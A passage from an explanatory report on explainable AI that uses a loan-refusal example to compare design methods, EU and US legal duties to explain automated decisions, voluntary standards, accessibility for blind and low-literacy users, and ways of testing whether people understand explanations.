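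Only three of the 330 principles deal with trade-offs. One that Hughes and colleagues quote concerns the trade-off between a system's accuracy and its explainability. Another is that designers should balance novelty, plausibility and agreement with the user's mental model. Neither addresses the conflict between an explanation's appeal to users and its faithfulness to the model, although the call for simplicity makes that conflict hard to avoid.

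### Question-driven design, step by step

Liao and colleagues argued in 2021 that general guidelines are not specific enough to determine what a particular product should explain, and proposed that design teams work from their own users' questions instead. Many other frameworks are now available. In 2025, researchers who gathered 73 papers on XAI frameworks wrote guiding questions to help teams compare the frameworks and choose one. They also found gaps in how the frameworks' developers had evaluated them.

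The question-driven process has four steps. A lender could apply it to its refusals as follows.

**Collect questions.** The lender's designers interview refused applicants. They first make sure that everyone understands what the system does, then ask what it would have to answer to be useful and trustworthy. For each question they also ask why the person wants to know and what a good answer would look like. Two applicants may both ask why the lender refused them, one because they suspect a mistake in their file and the other because they want to know whether to apply again. (If the designers cannot reach any applicants, they can use the XAI question bank as a checklist.)

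In the analysis step, the designers group similar questions and decide which groups matter most, by counting or by a team vote. They also turn the reasons behind the questions into design requirements. In the hospital project described earlier, all nine participants asked why a patient was at risk. Six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data and four asked about performance. None of the performance questions mentioned a standard accuracy measure. Participants wanted to know, for instance, which patients the system might work less well for. One of the team's five requirements was to help users find the most actionable next step.

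The lender's interviews might produce two requirements: help applicants check their facts, and help them decide what to do before they apply again. But ranking questions by frequency has the same weakness as counting principles. If only one applicant in 20 asks about postcodes, that question will rank last.

Designers and engineers then work together to **match each priority question to an explanation**. The hospital team chose its method for showing important features partly because it could reuse code from an earlier project. The engineers doubted that a general description of the system's weaknesses would be much use, so the team decided to show the uncertainty of each prediction instead. The team had already chosen a neural network, but a team that starts earlier can choose a simpler model that people can read directly.

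The lender's first draft of the screen lists all four counterfactuals for the refused applicant. Two of them don't meet the requirement to help applicants decide what to do next, because the applicant can do nothing about the missed payment and little about the postcode. The draft therefore needs revising.

The hospital team found the same fault in its first draft. The algorithm had listed the factors whose removal would most reduce a patient's predicted risk, including earlier emergency visits and mood disorders. One participant had already warned about such advice in an interview: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers changed the algorithm to stop suggesting features the team considered unchangeable. With help from medical experts, the team also linked the remaining factors to actions staff could take. Pneumonia risk came with a link to order a vaccine, and smoking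 came with links to support programmes.

The lender would similarly keep the income and debt changes and perhaps add a link to debt advice. It would then show the new screen to applicants, ask them to rate it against each requirement, and revise it again.

The shorter list no longer mentions the postcode. This does no harm as long as the applicant can still see, in the answer to the why-question, that the postcode lowered the score by five points. The hospital prototype had a separate panel for this, ranking a patient's features by their contribution to the risk. But a lender short of space might keep only the list of useful changes, which would not conflict with the requirements from its interviews. Liao and colleagues urge teams to discuss whether post hoc methods are reliable enough for their setting, but their four steps do not include comparing the finished screen with the model.

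The evidence for the process is modest. Liao and colleagues developed it with 21 practitioners at one company and tried it on two projects, one of which had completed only the first half of the process. For proprietary reasons, they did not publish the final hospital system or the last round of user research. The published case shows that the process can catch a bad draft before release, but not that staff understood the predictions better or that any patient received better care.

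### A design based on what users already believe

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) began with users' beliefs about the subject of the decision rather than users' questions about the system. Their example is software that decides whether an online product review is fake.

Ten people judged reviews while thinking aloud. All ten had a university degree, and several worked or studied in computing. They tended to trust short reviews in plain language that mentioned both good and bad points. They were suspicious of long, detailed reviews, contradictions, repeated urging to buy and studio-quality photographs.

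The researchers wrote these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT. They instructed the model to classify a review as real or fake, then name at least two or three cues and explain how a person would perceive each one and how it influenced the verdict. A second prompt asked for the result to be rewritten as a short, convincing and trustworthy text for shoppers. For one review, the text pointed out that the reviewer had described the product as both a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

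For comparison, the researchers used a standard method that colours the words in a review according to their influence on a classifier's output. They showed both explanations to 166 online shoppers, who each compared them for six reviews on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better). The text won on every measure:

| Measure | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
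| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

Many participants found the coloured words confusing or arbitrary, though a few liked how quickly they could read them. Some found the texts too long, and several suggested combining the texts with the coloured words.

Five of the six results, all except mental effort, mostly reflect one general preference. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and trust, help with the decision and persuasiveness correlated almost as strongly with both. Naveed and colleagues also analysed the 996 sets of ratings as if each came from a different person, although every participant had supplied six sets. This overstates the precision of the results, but a preference this large would probably still appear in a stricter analysis.

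It is harder to tell what caused the preference, because the text and the highlighting differed in format and explained two different classifiers. The researchers defend the comparison as specific to this task, because real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so single words explain little. But they did not test a ChatGPT explanation written without the cues from the interviews. Participants might have liked that just as much, in which case the interviews would have added nothing. Relatedly, Mangold and colleagues found that researchers who test a whole system with users often neglect to evaluate its explanations, even though a good result for the system does not show that the explanations helped.

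The study also did not measure whether people made better decisions. Shoppers rated how much an explanation helped them but did not have to identify fake reviews on their own. ChatGPT classified every review in the test correctly, so the results do not show whether a persuasive explanation would have led shoppers to accept a wrong classification.

Naveed and colleagues say that an explanation can help people make sense of a decision without being faithful to the model, and that they did not intend the prompt to reproduce the classifier's logic. They did prompt ChatGPT to base its verdict on cues such as style and level of detail, which may have brought the explanation closer to the real basis of the decision, but they did not test whether it had. One of the three questions used to score understandability was which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. Participants could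 judge only whether an explanation seemed more transparent, since they could not compare either one with the classifier.

The interviews also showed that shoppers' beliefs about fake reviews can be wrong. One participant had thought that fake reviews were long and polished, and learned during the session that they need not be. Another said that people who write fake reviews adapt. An explanation that cites a review's length as a warning sign will make sense to shoppers who already hold that belief, but it may strengthen the belief even where it is wrong.

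## What do laws and official standards require of an explanation?

Lenders can choose whether to follow published design guidelines, but they must obey the law. In the European Union, an applicant refused credit by an automated system can demand an explanation. In the United States, a lender must give its reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. Both duties concern whether the applicant can understand the explanation and whether it accurately describes the system, but with different emphasis.

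### The EU right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions about a person that have legal or similarly significant effects. One of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system.

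The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its assessment. The agency claimed a trade secret and challenged the order in court, but lost in 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, nevertheless decided that the agency had told her enough.

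CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

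The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to achieve this. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex.

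The explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the system used. The judges added that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so the judgment gives legal support to a method that XAI researchers already used.

The words "actually applied" matter because the agency's account did not seem to match what had happened. Even an easily understood account would not be enough if it described a different calculation. If the Vienna court confirms the mismatch, the agency will have to explain why the real profiling produced a different result from the one it reported to CK.

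CK may still be unable to check the explanation herself. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to verify it, but the Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt the expert's list. Her right to check that her personal data are correct comes from another part of Article 15. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

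The one-sentence letter about the missed payment and the debts is probably inadequate, because it leaves out the lender's use of income and postcode. Sending only the formula would also be risky. It has only four terms, but the applicant would need to know what the units and the cut-off meant.

The lender might avoid the duty if a loan officer made the real decision, because the right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Having an officer routinely approve whatever the score recommends would be a weak defence. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

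### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which people take part. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. (The lender's formula could count as AI if the lender learned the weights from past loans. The Act's recitals exclude rules that people alone have written.)

Article 13 sets out what a provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) owes a deployer (the organisation that uses it). The provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also supply instructions that are complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to the deployer. If the lender bought its scoring system from a software company, that company would owe these instructions to the lender, and the applicant could not claim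 them.

Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation. It applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender, as deployer, must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right would therefore still apply if a loan officer were involved. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so the GDPR remains the main source for fully automated refusals.

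Both articles were originally due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, the EU published an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July. Legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. The new dates differ by article:

- **Article 13** belongs to Chapter III of the Act. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.
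- **Article 86** belongs to Chapter IX, which the new timetable does not postpone, and the Omnibus left its wording alone. It therefore kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

The earlier date helps the applicant little, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system is already in use when Chapter III starts to apply, the Act covers its operators only if the design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) On a literal reading, an applicant refused in 2026 has no effective claim under Article 86, and neither would one refused in 2028 if the lender still used its old system unchanged.

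### US rules on refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to explain refusals. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score, even if it gives both numbers.

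Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it scored, and no principal reason may be left out. The lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant cannot see how that factor relates to repaying a loan. A lender therefore may not replace an odd reason with a more plausible one.

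The commentary requires lenders to do much less to help applicants understand the reasons. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of the clearer "too short a period of residence". A refused applicant could receive a notice that says only "postcode" and not know what was wrong with their postcode. The CFPB also considers giving more than four reasons unlikely to help, although it sets no fixed number.

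Lenders can choose their reasons in several ways. One method in the commentary finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. For the lender's formula, this gives the same numbers as SHAP did. Another method uses the average of applicants who only just passed. Suppose that group has a mean income of €40,000, mean debts of €15,000 and an average of 0.5 missed payments, and that 40% live in a group A postcode. Their average score is 41, and the two methods give the refused applicant different results:

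| Factor | Points relative to all applicants | Points relative to those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −4 | +8 |
| Debts | −6 | −3 |
| Missed payments | −9 | −6 |
| Postcode | −5 | −4 |
| Total | −24 | −5 |

The missed payment ranks first under both methods, but under the second the postcode moves from third place to second and income is no longer a reason. Both answers are true, and the CFPB accepts both methods. A lender that wanted to give only two reasons could keep the postcode out of its letter by choosing the first method, but it would then have to defend the claim that the postcode, which accounted for five of the 24 lost points, was not a principal reason.

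The CFPB also published two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covers credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covers the use of standard forms. According to a passage reproduced by Compliance Alliance, a lender breaks the law if the reasons it gives are too broad or vague to inform the applicant.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) described the withdrawal as not necessarily final. The circulars only interpreted Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, however complex their models are.

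Applicants can now do less with the reasons they are given. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) summarises amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 and removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. An applicant who learns that a postcode counted in the decision can therefore no longer rely on that test under Regulation B. The concern behind the test remains. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, as PYMNTS reported in *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

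### Voluntary standards and guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the two demands most clearly, in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312, 2021). The principles are voluntary:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
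- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

NIST's first principle sets no standard of quality, so an incomprehensible or false explanation would satisfy it. NIST also distinguishes an accurate explanation from an accurate decision. For example, a lender could accurately explain how its formula rejected someone who would have repaid the loan.

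NIST acknowledges that its second and third principles can conflict, as they do in the lender's one-sentence letter and its formula. NIST does not rank the two principles or set a minimum for either, so a lender could not settle a dispute about the letter by citing them.

The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way that humans can understand. The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) is a guide to choosing explanation methods. It sets out what developers, users and other groups may want from explanations, describes methods that could meet those aims, and advises on their use over a system's life. A lender could follow its advice on choosing a method and still explain a particular loan refusal badly.

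The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for data science and AI. The two organisations had asked citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester when people would want an explanation. The jurors cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice than in medical cases, where they tended to put the system's performance first.

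The guidance describes six types of explanation. The rationale gives the reasons for a decision in accessible, non-technical language. The others cover who is responsible, what data the organisation used, what it did to make decisions fair, how safe and reliable the system is, and what effects it may have. A refused applicant might therefore learn whom to ask for a human review as well as how their score was produced. The ICO and the Turing Institute also advise organisations to use opaque models only after considering the risks, and only with tools that can explain the models adequately.

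The ICO's guidance is not a statutory code, so failing to follow it is not in itself a breach of the law. The ICO marked it as under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act, which rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions, became law in June 2025. Organisations can still use its six types of explanation as a checklist, but its account of the law may be out of date.

### A letter for the refused applicant

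The sources differ most in how much they spell out. Accessibility rules for digital services are a separate matter.

| Source | Being understood | Being true to the system |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Concise, intelligible and easily accessible | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| AI Act Article 13 | Clear and comprehensible to the deployer | Complete and correct instructions |
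| AI Act Article 86 | Clear and meaningful to the affected person | No separate test; must cover the system's role and the decision's main elements |
| Regulation B | Specific reasons, but not how or why they counted | Factors actually scored, with no principal reason left out |
| NIST | A principle of its own | A principle of its own |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Methods suited to each group's aims | No pass mark for a particular explanation |
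| ICO and Turing Institute | Accessible, non-technical reasons | The actual reasons, with suitable tools for opaque models |

The lender could meet the main demands on both sides with a short letter:

> You scored 36 points and needed 40. Compared with our average applicant, you lost 9 points for a missed payment, 6 for your debts, 5 for your postcode and 4 for your income. You would have qualified with €5,000 more income, about €6,700 less debt, no missed payment or a postcode in our group A.

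The letter lists all the data the lender used and shows what would have changed the result. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests that this could be enough. The letter also gives the size of each effect, which Regulation B does not require. A US lender would have to add a standard notice about discrimination. The applicant would know that the postcode mattered and could ask the lender to justify using it.

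Anyone at the lender can check this letter against the formula. If the lender used a neural network, the points would come from a post hoc method, and two such methods can disagree, as SHAP and LIME did over the postcode. European judges require an account of the procedure actually applied, and the CFPB requires reasons that accurately describe the factors scored. Neither has specified how closely a post hoc approximation must match the model or how a lender should measure the match. The CFPB came closest in a footnote to its 2022 circular, warning that lenders must be able to validate such approximations and that this may be impossible for some models. It later withdrew the circular.

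## Who can use the explanations, and who is left out?

The lender's letter is short and accurate, but a blind applicant cannot read it on paper, and an applicant who struggles with the language or with averages may not follow it. Other formats require more of the reader. A saliency map requires sight, and a bar chart of attributions requires both sight and enough numeracy to know what a bar to the left of zero means.

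*The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) points out that blind people who use a phone app to identify objects can see neither the photograph nor a saliency map laid over it. A sighted person who doubts the answer can look at the object, but a blind person is using the app because they can't. Existing apps tend to offer a confidence percentage instead, which does not show what the classifier relied on.

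Words are the obvious replacement because software can deliver them as text, speech or braille. But speech is slow, braille displays are not available everywhere, and a description can be wrong or focus on the wrong details. Choudhury also points out that blind people can check only some details with another sense. They can feel the shape of a can, for instance, but not its colour, so an explanation that mentions the shape gives them a chance to catch a mistake.

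### How little research there is

For *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research*, Nwokoye, Peixoto and colleagues (2024) searched eight databases for work from 2019 to 2024 on AI explanations for people with sight loss. Only four of the 727 papers they found were relevant. Three discussed problems and opportunities, and the fourth presented a system that turns CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to keep out bots, into text. Nwokoye and colleagues could not tell how that system used explanations or whether any users had tested it.

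Choudhury later searched four leading publication venues for accessibility research and found 1,092 papers that mentioned both accessibility and machine learning. Of these, 147 also used a term such as "explainable", but only five were about accessible explanations or closely related problems. Five more came from other sources. The search left out words such as "trust" and "uncertainty", which returned too many results to check, so it probably missed some relevant work.

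In *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 79 papers that had tested explanations on users, to see whether the participants included disabled people. Three papers mentioned colour blindness, and one of those included people who reported some visual impairment. None of the others reported participants with sight loss or any other disability, although researchers who did not ask could have included some without knowing.

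### Tests with blind and low-vision users

Peixoto and colleagues also built a web page that predicts traffic flow from road sensors and explains each prediction with LIME or SHAP, in either a simplified or a detailed version. Six accessibility experts assessed it and mainly recommended adding a written description to every chart. Ten people with sight loss then signed up for an online session. Four attended, but one left because of technical problems, so the results come from two blind people and one with low vision.

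All three participants said the detailed explanations contained more information but the simplified ones gave a better overall understanding. They preferred paragraphs or short points to complex charts. Tables were hard to picture even when the software read the row headings aloud. One participant could not follow the detailed SHAP explanation despite its written description.

A one-hour session with three people can reveal faults in a design but not how common those faults are. The researchers also asked which version a fictional blind traffic manager would prefer, and reported no score for how well the participants themselves understood a prediction.

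In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people in the United States who use screen readers, which read a screen aloud or send its contents to a braille display. All had used AI tools such as ChatGPT or apps that describe photographs. The interviews covered several styles of explanation, including descriptive details, rules, comparisons and dialogue, and participants overwhelmingly preferred dialogue. One complained that apps describe a whole scene when the user wants to know about a single item. Another wanted a short description first and the option to ask for more.

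The participants already had ways of checking an app's answers. One scanned a can's barcode before asking the app what the can was. Another took three or four photographs from different angles and believed the app if it kept giving the same answer. For money or documents, one participant would give up on the app and call a human volunteer.

Scanning the barcode is a better check than taking more photographs because it provides independent evidence. A classifier that misreads one photograph of a bottle may misread the next three in the same way. Dialogue has a similar weakness. One participant described asking whether a shirt was really red and being told it was maroon. Sakib and colleagues regard such exchanges as a way to contest the system's output, but the participant could not see which answer was right. A system that changes its answer when questioned might also replace a correct answer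 with a wrong one.

Participants often blamed themselves for the app's mistakes. "It's garbage in, garbage out", said one, who suspected the lighting or the distance from the camera. Sometimes they will be right, but they can't tell when. Sakib and colleagues therefore recommend that apps report whether a poor photograph or the model caused the error. They expect AI agents to make the problem worse. Users can't check an agent's scheduling decision by taking more photographs from different angles, and once the agent has sent a message, it is too late to call a volunteer.

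There is even less evidence on other disabilities. Choudhury argues that deaf people face a smaller gap than blind people, because captions are already text and many explanations of audio models are visual. One example is the spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in a sound, but most people find it hard to read. There is also very little research on whether deaf users learn from explanations how a captioning system behaves.

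Nwokoye and colleagues found discussion and case studies about older people and people with cognitive disabilities, on subjects such as ageing at home and mental health support, but no clear user tests of explanations. Their survey concentrated on sight loss, so such tests may exist outside the papers they found. Short sentences and familiar words are a sensible starting point for these readers, but these reviews contain no evidence on how much to simplify or what readers miss as a result.

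### Turning a chart into speech

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the usual benchmark for whether disabled people can use a web page. Among other things, they require a text alternative for images that carry information. A related standard, WAI-ARIA, covers the hidden labels that screen readers use to identify parts of a page. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, requires many consumer services in the EU, including banking, to be accessible. A lender that explains its refusals on a screen should therefore make the reasons as accessible as the application form.

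The label "heat map of a horse photograph" gives blind users a text alternative to a saliency map but does not explain the classifier's decision. A useful label would be "The classifier relied mostly on the copyright tag and hardly at all on the horse". Someone has to identify the tag to write this, because the map only marks where the hottest pixels are. If a second AI model identifies the objects instead, it can make mistakes that a blind user would have trouble detecting.

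Suppose the lender's website shows the four attributions from the refused applicant's letter as bars to the left of zero. This chart is easier to describe because its bars already have names. A description can still go wrong if it only explains how to read the chart, which a blind user can't see. The traffic page that Peixoto and colleagues built had this problem. The text for its simplified LIME chart explained that a higher bar meant more influence, but did not name the features or give their values. The text for the detailed SHAP chart told users to look at whether a feature's values went with positive or negative contributions.

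The lender should put the content of the chart into words instead. It could begin with a message that takes less than 20 seconds to hear:

> We did not approve your loan. You scored 36 points and needed 40. Compared with our average applicant, you lost the most points for your missed payment, then for your debts, your postcode and your income. You can say "more" to hear the figures.

An applicant who asked for more would hear:

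> You lost 9 points because you missed one payment, and most applicants missed none. You lost 6 points because you owe €20,000, and the average is €10,000. You lost 5 points because of your postcode: half our applicants live in areas that earn extra points, and you do not. You lost 4 points because you earn €50,000, and the average is €55,000.

The order of the items replaces the bars' lengths, and "you lost" replaces the minus sign. Each number comes with its comparison, so the listener does not have to remember a column heading. The first message names all four factors, including the postcode, for applicants who stop listening after it. The lender would have to test the wording with blind applicants, who would still need to be comfortable with points and averages to follow it.

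### Users with little schooling or experience of AI

Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, showed simplified explanations to 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, India. The workers, all women, had 14 years' experience on average, and 80% had at most a high-school education. Each used a mock-up app, with no AI model behind it, to photograph a doll the researchers had coloured yellow. The app then displayed a diagnosis of jaundice with pictures in the style of LIME and SHAP.

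The pictures highlighted the parts of the body that had supposedly influenced the diagnosis. Most of the women thought the highlighted parts had jaundice, although they knew that it affects the whole body. Only one of the 35 could use the colour bar, which showed how much each area had contributed. Some interpreted several pictures of the same baby as a story about its illness. Many read −0.000010 as 10, and one mistook 95% confidence for a body temperature in Fahrenheit.

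The researchers kept simplifying the pictures. Before the interviews, they removed red because Indian health campaigns use it to signal danger. They later tried pink, then replaced colours with outlines and written labels. This helped a few participants, but most still thought the pictures showed symptoms. One thought the stomach mattered most because it had the biggest circle, but the circle was bigger only because the stomach covers a larger area. Since the design changed during the study, the results can't show how much each change helped.

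Translation also caused trouble. The closest Hindi word to "predicted" also means "prophecy", which led one participant to conclude that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one. This interpretation was safer than the view of a colleague who said that "a machine can never be wrong".

Despite their confusion, the women strongly wanted the app to include explanations. They hoped to learn from them and use them to convince families that a diagnosis was not arbitrary. One said the researchers should keep the explanations only if health workers could understand them. Explanations strengthened trust in the app among women who had misread them. When a picture contradicted their intuition, participants doubted their own knowledge of jaundice. Users' desire for an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it works.

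Letting people experiment with an AI system may be more promising than redesigning a visual explanation. *ASHABot* (2024), a paper about a chatbot for Indian community health workers, describes earlier research on "explorable" explanations, which let workers with little training compare what they expect an AI system to do with what it actually does. The paper credits these explanations with reducing overreliance.

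### Who takes part in user studies

Studies of AI explanations rarely recruit participants like health workers in rural India. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. Almost half (48.1%) did not give the participants' country or region. Of the 107 that did, 81.3% sampled only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries, where about 12% of the world's population lives. Half of the 107 included participants from the United States.

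Researchers seldom limited their conclusions accordingly. Of the 107 papers, 75 (70.1%) contained at least one claim about the results that applied to users or people in general, and 63 of those 75 had only Western samples. Papers with broader conclusions did not have significantly more diverse samples. Peters and Carman also examined 34 literature reviews of such studies and found that 32 did not comment on the Western bias. One overly broad claim they cite is the statement in Miller's survey that people rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event.

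Peters and Carman had already used the same literature search for *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), which covers 220 papers. Of these, 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 152 studies meant to test only lay users, 70.4% showed no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background. A study of lay users recruited online could therefore include many programmers who already knew how to read an importance score.

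The figures on generalisation probably overstate somewhat how often papers overgeneralise, because a single sentence such as "users prefer X" was enough to put a paper in the general category, even if the paper qualified the claim elsewhere. The search ended in July 2022, so it can't show whether practice has improved since. But the sampling figures don't depend on how the papers were worded, and they mean that most advice on what users want is based on studies of Western users.

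### Do people in different cultures want different explanations?

In the psychology studies that Peters and Carman cite, participants in the United States tended to explain another person's action by that person's character, attitudes or beliefs. Participants in India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited circumstances such as social norms or economic conditions. For example, an American might explain a bank robbery by the robber's greed, while someone from one of the other countries might mention poverty. In other experiments, East Asian participants preferred more detailed explanations than Western participants did.

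Peters and Carman suspect that the same differences affect how people respond to AI. Of the 206 studies, 88.8% tested explanations based on factors inside the model, and only seven considered social rules, context or other outside factors. None compared how people from different cultures responded to the two kinds, so the idea remains untested. For example, a person who blames poverty for a robbery may still want to know which numbers led to their loan application being rejected. Peters and Carman also warn against treating everyone in a country as culturally alike, and recommend that researchers record nationality, language and ethnic background separately.

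Adapting an explanation to a culture could also change what it claims. In one of their examples, learning software tells a student that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. Their alternative is to tell the student that the exercise suited most users at that level. This adds a claim about other users, which could be false even if the software had matched the student's level correctly. The lender could tell every applicant that its rules require 40 points. That would be true and might suit some readers better, but the refused applicant would still need to know why they scored 36.

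## How do researchers test whether people understand an explanation?

Researchers ask people whether they understand an explanation, but also set tasks that people can fail, such as predicting the model's decision on a new case. Explanations increased the trust of health workers in Uttar Pradesh even when they had misread the pictures, so if applicants told the lender that they understood its letter, that would be weak evidence that they did.

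### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers were judging explanations on the principle that "you'll know it when you see it". They divided evaluation into three levels by who takes part and what they do. The loan examples are illustrations.

| Level | Who takes part | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
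| Application-grounded | Real users on the real task, or part of it | Loan officers decide applications with and without explanations, and the lender counts the errors they catch |
| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise, on a simplified task | Volunteers read letters about invented applicants and predict the lender's next decisions |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program scores the explanation, for example by counting the terms in the formula |

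An application-grounded test gives the strongest evidence because it measures how well the system serves its purpose, but it requires trained people's time. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones written by people. If a loan officer's own letter helps applicants more than the automated one, the lender can see how much the automated letter could improve.

Human-grounded tests are cheaper and can involve many more people. They suit general questions, such as which explanations people can follow when they have little time.

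A functionally grounded test costs least, but researchers first have to show that its score matters to people. For instance, counting the terms in the lender's formula does not show that any applicant understands it. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such tests when earlier experiments with people have validated the kind of model, when the method is at an early stage, or when experiments on people would be unethical.

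### Satisfaction and trust questionnaires

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman and colleagues distinguished between an explanation's goodness and users' satisfaction with it. Researchers who did not build the system should judge goodness, using a checklist. Users judge their own satisfaction, or how well they feel they understand the system after using it. On the paper's Explanation Satisfaction Scale, they rate how strongly they agree with seven statements about qualities such as whether the explanation was understandable, complete, sufficiently detailed and useful.

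Questionnaires are quick, and users are the best source on some of these points. A refused applicant can say whether the letter had too much detail, but not whether it was accurate, because they have not seen the formula.

A questionnaire is reliable if its items give consistent results, and valid if it measures what its designers intended. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that researchers widely use the satisfaction scale but have not validated it psychometrically. Mangold and colleagues' 2025 review found a lack of validation in the field and called for new validated questionnaires, which suggests that no accepted replacement existed at the time.

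People also tend to give similar answers to questions about different qualities. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated explanations in 30 scenarios for completeness, consistency, trust and other qualities, and most of the average ratings rose and fell together. Complexity was an exception, because satisfaction was highest when an explanation was neither too simple nor too complex. A high completeness rating may therefore mean little more than that people liked the explanation.

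Another problem with trust ratings is that a higher score is not always better. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should increase trust only where the system deserves it. If the lender's model often refuses people who would have repaid, a good explanation might well lower a loan officer's trust.

### Asking people how the system works

Researchers can also examine a user's mental model directly, for example with a knowledge test. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes a study in which researchers asked people why an AI system might fail. The lender could ask readers of its letter to list everything that lowered the applicant's score. A reader who lists only the missed payment has left out three of the four factors.

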